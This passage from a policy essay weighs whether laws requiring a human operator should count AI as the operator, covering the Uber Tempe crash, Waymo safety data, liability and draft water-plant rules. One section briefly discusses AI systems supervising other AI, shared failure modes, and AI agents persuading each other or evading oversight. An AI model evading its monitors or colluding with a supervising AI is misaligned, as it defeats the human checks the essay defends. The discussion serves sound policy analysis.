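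The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force, so the crash doesn't show that the job was impossible. Uber's choices, though, show how a company can make failure more likely. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

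The operator had a valid license, considerable driving experience and training on the system, and the NTSB ruled out all three as factors in the crash. A law that required only a trained, licensed person in the driver's seat would not have prevented it. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies, before they test, to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. A single crash can't show how often human supervisors fail or how many crashes they prevent.

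### Who takes the blame

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over the system's behavior.

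Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the detective. Yet his department had chosen to use the software, which the chief had said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. The operator could have braked, so she had more control than the argument assumes. But she had no say in the decisions to disable the Volvo's emergency braking or to make her work alone. The NTSB weighed both her conduct and Uber's, but only she received a criminal punishment.

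The blame argument rests on case histories, which can't show how often required humans become scapegoats. A required human need not become one, because a legislature can make one party supervise the machine and another pay for the harm it causes, as Germany did for driverless vehicles. The danger is greater where a law requires a human but doesn't say who is responsible for what the machine does.

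### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The best evidence on removing a human who performs the task comes from Waymo. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Sataua reported in November.

These data come from Waymo, and the result depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. But even if the true human crash rate were half Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

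The data provide much less evidence about deaths. US drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving would be expected to produce only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The result also doesn't show how safe another company's software or self-driving trucks would be. And Waymo's remote staff help cars that run into trouble, so this is the record of a driverless system that still involves people.

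The 82 percent figure would not include the construction-closure and highway-patrol incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November, because Waymo says they involved no injuries or collisions. The incidents are consistent with that figure, but they show that many cars running the same software may make the same mistake in unusual situations, a weakness that an average over ordinary driving can hide.

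For a law like the Take the Wheel Act, the Waymo data are fairly strong evidence that requiring a human to drive would lead to more injuries on the kinds of streets where Waymo already operates, if people took the same trips. They are weak evidence about freeways. They also don't show whether a self-driving car should carry a human supervisor, because Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, not with supervised cars.

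### Can an AI do the reviewing?

If people are unreliable overseers, a regulator might consider letting a second AI system do the job. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one demanding form of review by asking AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, and humans an estimated 77 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from that. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models did about as well as guessing and a third did worse.

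This is a reason not to assume that a model good at doing research is also good at judging it. But it is weak evidence about whether an AI could check loan refusals or X-rays, where there is often a clearer right answer. The test also measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal is better.

A more modest role for a second system is to decide when a person should see the first one's advice. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest knee scans would have prevented 41.7 percent of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician, but also 3.2 percent of the cases in which it corrected one. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6 percent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from January 2026, found that withholding poor predictions helped when the human was better at the task than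 the AI, but that showing every prediction was better when the AI outperformed the human. Both studies calculated how clinicians would behave, and neither tested such a filter with clinicians.

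## Should regulators redefine the operator or keep the human?

To settle who should count as the operator, a regulator has to decide who is responsible for mistakes and whether affected people have a claim to a human decision. Evidence about accuracy can't settle those questions. Some would redefine the operator to include the AI, while others would keep the requirement for a human operator. A third group would define the operator separately for each function, so that each duty goes to the person or system that can perform it and a named company is responsible for all of them.

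The choice predates today's systems. In *Backseat Driving* (2012), Bryant Walker Smith listed the possible drivers of an automated car: no one, a natural person such as the owner or an occupant, a company, or a combination that depends on context. Smith, a law professor, has since settled on the company.

### The case for redefinition

Google asked NHTSA for a redefinition in 2015, the agency granted most of it, and Florida's legislature later wrote its own. The main argument for redefinition is that a legal duty has to apply to someone. If a traffic code requires "the driver" to stop for a school bus, a car without a driver arguably has no duty to stop. Defining the software as the driver keeps that duty in force and lets engineers know what the law requires of their product.

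Smith objected at the time of the Google letter that treating computers as drivers does not give them "rights or responsibilities", according to Stanford CIS's *The government has officially declared that autonomous cars are their own drivers*. He is right, so a redefinition also has to name someone who can be penalized. Texas's does this for traffic tickets, but Florida's does not.

Redefinition can also spare manufacturers some unnecessary equipment, although it did not free Google from the brake pedal requirement. Opponents reply that people other than drivers may use the equipment. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told senators that firefighters and police need access to some kind of manual controls, with safeguards. They may have no time to look up each company's instructions, and NHTSA already keeps 636 emergency guides for electric vehicles alone.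 A firefighter in thick gloves may be unable to use a phone, and noise may drown out the remote employee speaking through the car's loudspeaker. These problems are a good reason to require controls for firefighters, but a regulator can do that directly, without requiring a pedal designed for a driver.

Reinterpreting a rule is also faster than amending it. NHTSA answered Google in under three months but still hasn't finished amending the brake standard. However, a court or the next administration can undo an interpretation almost as quickly as the agency issued it.

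Redefining "driver" may also be unnecessary. Smith argued in a 2014 article, summarized in Smith's *Publications*, that letting a computer steer, brake and accelerate without real-time human supervision was probably already legal in the United States. Where no rule prevents this, a new definition gains little and may lead courts to infer that "driver" means a human wherever it has not been redefined.

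Orly Lobel would go further than redefinition. She has argued that the law should prohibit humans from intervening where they would reduce the benefits of automation and add error and bias. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who discuss her proposal in *Humans in the Loop*, knew of no such ban in 2023. Redefinition is milder because it lets a company do without a human but doesn't forbid one. It seems wiser while studies still conflict on whether the human helps.

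### The case for the human

Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, argues that AI should "complement professionals, not replace them". He expects this to produce better results, and he also thinks meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price use the term "warm body" for a human whom the law requires in order to preserve a job. They note that protecting doctors' jobs is fine unless the protected doctors injure more patients, and that professions often present job protection as error correction. A legislature may reasonably choose to protect jobs, but it should say so, because a rule meant to catch errors has to be tested, whereas counting the people employed is enough to judge a rule meant to preserve jobs.

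Human reviewers sometimes correct a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, it began taking their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that a human had reviewed. The reviewers may have received different cases, so the gap doesn't reliably measure their effect. Even with reviewers, the agency still wrongly accused far too many people. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination, though it could also have demanded a better system.

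Supporters of keeping a human operator also want someone to be answerable. But the law can easily hold someone responsible who had little chance of preventing the harm. Before the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017, its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realizing it. The notice showing which station had control was too small for them to notice. Ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. As of 2023, Crootof, Kaminski and Price knew of no consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system.

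They suggest that a human can fairly take responsibility when they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A regulator could use this as a test. If a rule can't give the human all four, it should hold the company responsible instead.

A person's claim to a human decision is harder to replace. The strong argument for it is that a machine's judgment, however accurate, treats a person as an object, while a human decision shows respect. Tal Zarsky, a law professor, has called this view "neo-Luddite". The weaker argument is that a human can hear about unusual circumstances, give reasons and let the person argue back. This argument is easier to defend, but it would no longer justify requiring a human if a machine could do all of these things.

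Public opinion gives the argument some support. In a 2021 study, people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data affected their view far more. But a right to a human can mean little in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European law grants a right to human intervention but gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

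Both forms of the argument carry little weight in some settings. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of an AI that predicts which sewers need maintenance, which hardly affects anyone's dignity. Criminal sentencing is at the other extreme, and France bans automated decisions in its courts.

The last argument is that removing a safeguard should require a vote. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, compared communities' power to set their own rules on automated vehicles to the release valve on a boiler. He would not advise any community to ban the vehicles, because he finds conventional driving much more frightening. But he thinks keeping a ban possible lets communities discuss whether to adopt one.

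Most drafters never considered whether a machine could be the operator, which weakens the claim that the old rules record a democratic choice to exclude machines. Whether an agency should settle the question alone still depends on what the rule protects. The public loses very little if NHTSA reads "driver" to include software in a rule about who may switch on the hazard lights. But when the point of a rule is to have a person watch a machine, counting software as that person removes a protection that people may be relying on, and they ought to have a chance to object beforehand. If the rule is a regulation, public notice and comment may be enough. Waiting for a vote also does harm where the machine is safer, because people get hurt in the meantime.

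### Splitting the word between several actors

Smith told the Senate in February that automated vehicles have drivers, and that "those drivers are the companies developing and deploying them". In his view, a company drives through its machine agents (hardware and software) and its human agents, such as the staff who assist cars remotely. The software has to obey traffic lights, the staff have to answer calls from the police, and the company is responsible for both.

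The law needs a precise rule for when responsibility passes between the company and the human. Under the model act described by Smith (2019), the "automated driving provider" becomes the legal driver when the car begins to drive itself and remains so until a person deliberately ends the automated driving. Responsibility would therefore not pass to whoever was in the seat if the system disengaged one second before a crash.

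Others support the same general approach. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. At the February hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell called for "true liability and accountability" for the companies, Land Line reported.

A company can hide what happened in a crash. After one of Cruise's robotaxis struck a pedestrian in 2023, the company showed regulators a video of another car hitting her first but did not mention that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Tesla insisted for years that it lacked key data about a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. Smith cites both cases as reasons to guarantee access to crash data. They also show why it helps to have a company to prosecute or sue. Cruise paid a criminal fine, and a jury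 awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. But the Tesla victims could sue only because they weren't customers, whose contracts require private arbitration. A law that makes a company answerable should also prevent it from using contracts to escape that duty.

A more serious problem is that making the company the driver doesn't guarantee that anybody is paying attention. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because they sent so many requests for help at dark traffic signals that the remote staff couldn't keep up. A federal advisory committee, with Smith as vice-chair, had warned about this kind of failure a year earlier. A rule that relies on remote staff has to address how many there are and what happens when every car needs help at once.

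With AI agents, it may also be unclear which company to name. One firm develops the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem". If all three were named, each might expect the others to act. Gaube and colleagues noticed this on a smaller scale in a hiring example, where two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. It is probably better to name one company that must answer to the public and let it recover its losses from the others, much as British insurers will be able to do after a crash.

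Crootof, Kaminski and Price take no position on whether to keep the human, and they admit that they generally disagree with each other about it. They want lawmakers to state the human's purpose, since different roles require different powers. For example, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains a decision just needs to understand it.

### Replacing a performer and replacing an overseer

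Redefining the operator makes the most sense when the human performs the task. If software replaces a truck driver, the law can still serve its purpose of safe driving, and a regulator can compare the software's crash rate with the driver's.

A lawmaker who requires someone to watch an AI system, however, has decided not to rely on that system alone. If the system can count as its own overseer, the requirement remains in law but no longer provides that precaution. If the system were good enough to need no watching, that would be a reason to repeal the requirement openly, but not to let the system oversee itself.

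Gaube and colleagues define oversight as something humans do, with technology at most in support, and so do Baum and Laux. But a definition can't prove that no machine could do the job. Machines already check people, as when a car brakes for a pedestrian the driver hasn't noticed. In a 2016 article on lethal weapons, Smith considered automated systems that limit the force humans use, and argued that a bias toward human authority could unduly preserve that authority.

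The distinction is hardest to apply when a separate AI supervises the first. The supervisor isn't checking its own work, and it isn't subject to boredom. Whether it counts as an outside check depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the process, which Baum and Laux acknowledge is a choice. The supervisor is outside the process if that means only the first AI's work, but part of it if that means everything the company has automated.

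How much protection the second system adds depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose the first makes a dangerous error on one day in 1,000, and the second misses one error in 100. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, a dangerous error goes undetected about once in 100,000 days. Now suppose that half of the first system's errors come from a fault that also keeps the second from detecting them, such as a broken sensor that both use. A dangerous error then goes undetected about once in 2,000 days, which is 50 times as often.

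When an AI's sensor fails, a person has an advantage over the AI if she can go and look at something else, but not if she only watches the same sensor's readings on a screen. A second AI could have some of that advantage if it had its own sensors, came from a different developer and could stop the first AI without its cooperation.

Independence is harder to secure between AI agents because one may persuade another to make a bad decision. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the capability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk. A system that can evade people might also evade an AI supervisor. For a simple hazard, a crude cutoff may be safer than an AI supervisor because it can't be persuaded.

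Even with a well-separated supervisor, people still have to choose the limits, notice if the supervisor gets worse and decide when to replace it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. They accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible when many AI systems interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

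A second AI could therefore do much of the real-time monitoring while people keep the other two layers. Baum and Laux similarly recommend adding an independent overseer at a higher level when one person has to both run a system and oversee it. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, so the people at that level need practice.

This arrangement can preserve an independent check, so an AI supervisor can be compatible with the distinction between performer and overseer. But interpreting "overseer" to include AI is the wrong way to allow it, because that would remove the human from all three layers at once. A lawmaker who wants the arrangement should specify what the second AI does and what people must still do. Where the law already requires that natural persons be able to oversee a system while it runs, as the EU AI Act does, the lawmaker would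 have to amend it first.

### Five ways to rewrite one clause

Suppose a state regulation says, "The operator shall monitor the water-treatment plant and halt dosing if readings exceed the limit." A state agency wrote it decades ago, when a pump added chlorine at a fixed rate and the operator watched a gauge. Another regulation requires operators to pass an examination. The statute authorizing both lets the agency make rules for safe treatment and impose fines on plant owners, but it doesn't define "operator". A town now wants an AI system to set the dose minute by minute, with nobody in the control room at night.

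The operator in the clause could be someone who performs a task or someone who oversees it. Watching a gauge is a task, and if the pump still ran at a fixed rate, an AI that watched the gauge would only be replacing a human watcher. But this AI also sets the dose, so if it were the operator, it would be checking its own work.

The clause also omits part of the human's job. Halting the chlorine stops an overdose, but a long halt may let undisinfected water reach people's homes. Halting is dangerous when a faulty sensor reads too high, so a good operator would test a sample by hand before leaving the chlorine off for long.

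A redefinition would leave the clause alone and add a sentence:

> "Operator" includes an AI system that controls treatment at the plant.

This draft is the shortest, but it fits worst because it makes the AI its own overseer. An inspector could feed the AI a false high reading to see whether dosing stops, but this would test only whether the AI reacts to readings, not whether it would notice a broken sensor. The agency might try to get the same result as the draft with an interpretive letter, but the examination rule suggests that "operator" in the regulation means a human.

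An equipment condition would look like this:

> Where a plant has manual dosing controls, the operator shall monitor the plant and halt dosing if readings exceed the limit. Where it has none, a shutoff with its own sensor shall halt dosing.

Without the second sentence, the town could escape the duty by removing the controls. NHTSA's brake proposal avoids that problem by keeping the stopping-distance requirement for every car, and the shutoff does the same here. The draft is still a little arbitrary, because a plant that kept its manual controls as a backup would need an operator all night and a plant that removed them would not.

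A duty transfer would name the organization that holds the plant's permit:

> The permit holder shall monitor the plant at all times and shall halt dosing within one minute if readings exceed the limit.

The permit holder could use people, software or both, and an inspector could check whether it met the time limit. But the permit holder may be the town, in which case the people who drank the water would also pay the fine. The agency might want to hold the AI's supplier responsible too, but it would probably need the legislature to change the statute, which lets it fine only owners.

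An exemption would apply to one plant for a limited time:

> Until December 31, 2028, the Millbrook plant may run at night without an operator on site if a shutoff with its own sensor is working and a certified operator can arrive within 30 minutes.

This would let the agency gather evidence before it changes the rule for everyone. But overdoses are rare, so two years without one would prove little, as did Aurora's ten hours of beacon use. The agency should require the plant to stage faults. If the shutoff worked in 60 out of 60 realistic trials, the agency could be fairly confident that it fails less than about 5 percent of the time, which may still be too often.

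The agency could also keep the human and make the job easier to do well:

> A certified natural person shall monitor the plant and halt dosing if readings exceed the limit. The owner shall give that person a sensor that the AI does not use and a switch that stops dosing without the AI's cooperation.

Inspectors could use Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight as a checklist. The person overseeing the system must have the right information, notice the signal and interpret it correctly. They must also have the skill and authority to act, and a workable action to take. Inspectors could test most of these conditions with an unannounced drill at 4 a.m.

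US railroad rules, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend as a model, require designers to keep a train's operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. They also make companies write down their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. A water plant, for example, could record the assumption that its operator will respond to an alarm within two minutes, and then test it. Staffing an eight-hour shift every night takes 56 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs, which is a modest cost for a city but a noticeable one for a small town.

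| Response | Who acts | Who answers | How to test compliance | Legal authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition | The AI | Unclear, probably the owner | Feed the AI false readings | Amended regulation; a letter would be risky |
| Equipment condition | The operator, or the shutoff where there are no manual controls | The operator or the owner | Check for controls; trigger the shutoff | Amended regulation |
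| Duty transfer | Whoever or whatever the permit holder chooses | The permit holder | Time the halt; inspect the records | Amended regulation; a new statute to reach the supplier |
| Exemption | The AI and the shutoff at night, with an operator on call | The exempted plant's owner | Stage faults; require reports | A statute that allows exemptions |
| Keeping the human | A certified person | The person for paying attention, the owner for the equipment | Unannounced drills | None to leave the clause alone; an amended regulation to add the sensor and switch |

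None of these drafts deals fully with a broken sensor at night. The shutoff would obey a false reading, and the last draft gives the person a second sensor but tells her only to halt dosing. The agency could combine several of the responses:

> The permit holder shall install a shutoff, with its own sensor, that halts dosing within one minute if readings exceed the limit. A certified natural person shall be able to stop dosing at any time, shall reach the plant within 30 minutes of any halt, and shall decide whether to restart dosing or close the plant. The permit holder is liable for any breach of this section.

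The machine handles the tasks that have to be done fast, and a person on call handles those that need judgment, so the agency never has to decide whether the AI is an "operator". The weak point is the person on call, who may go a year without a real alarm and be slow or out of practice when one comes. The agency would have to require regular drills, and if she kept failing them, it would need to put someone back in the control room at night.
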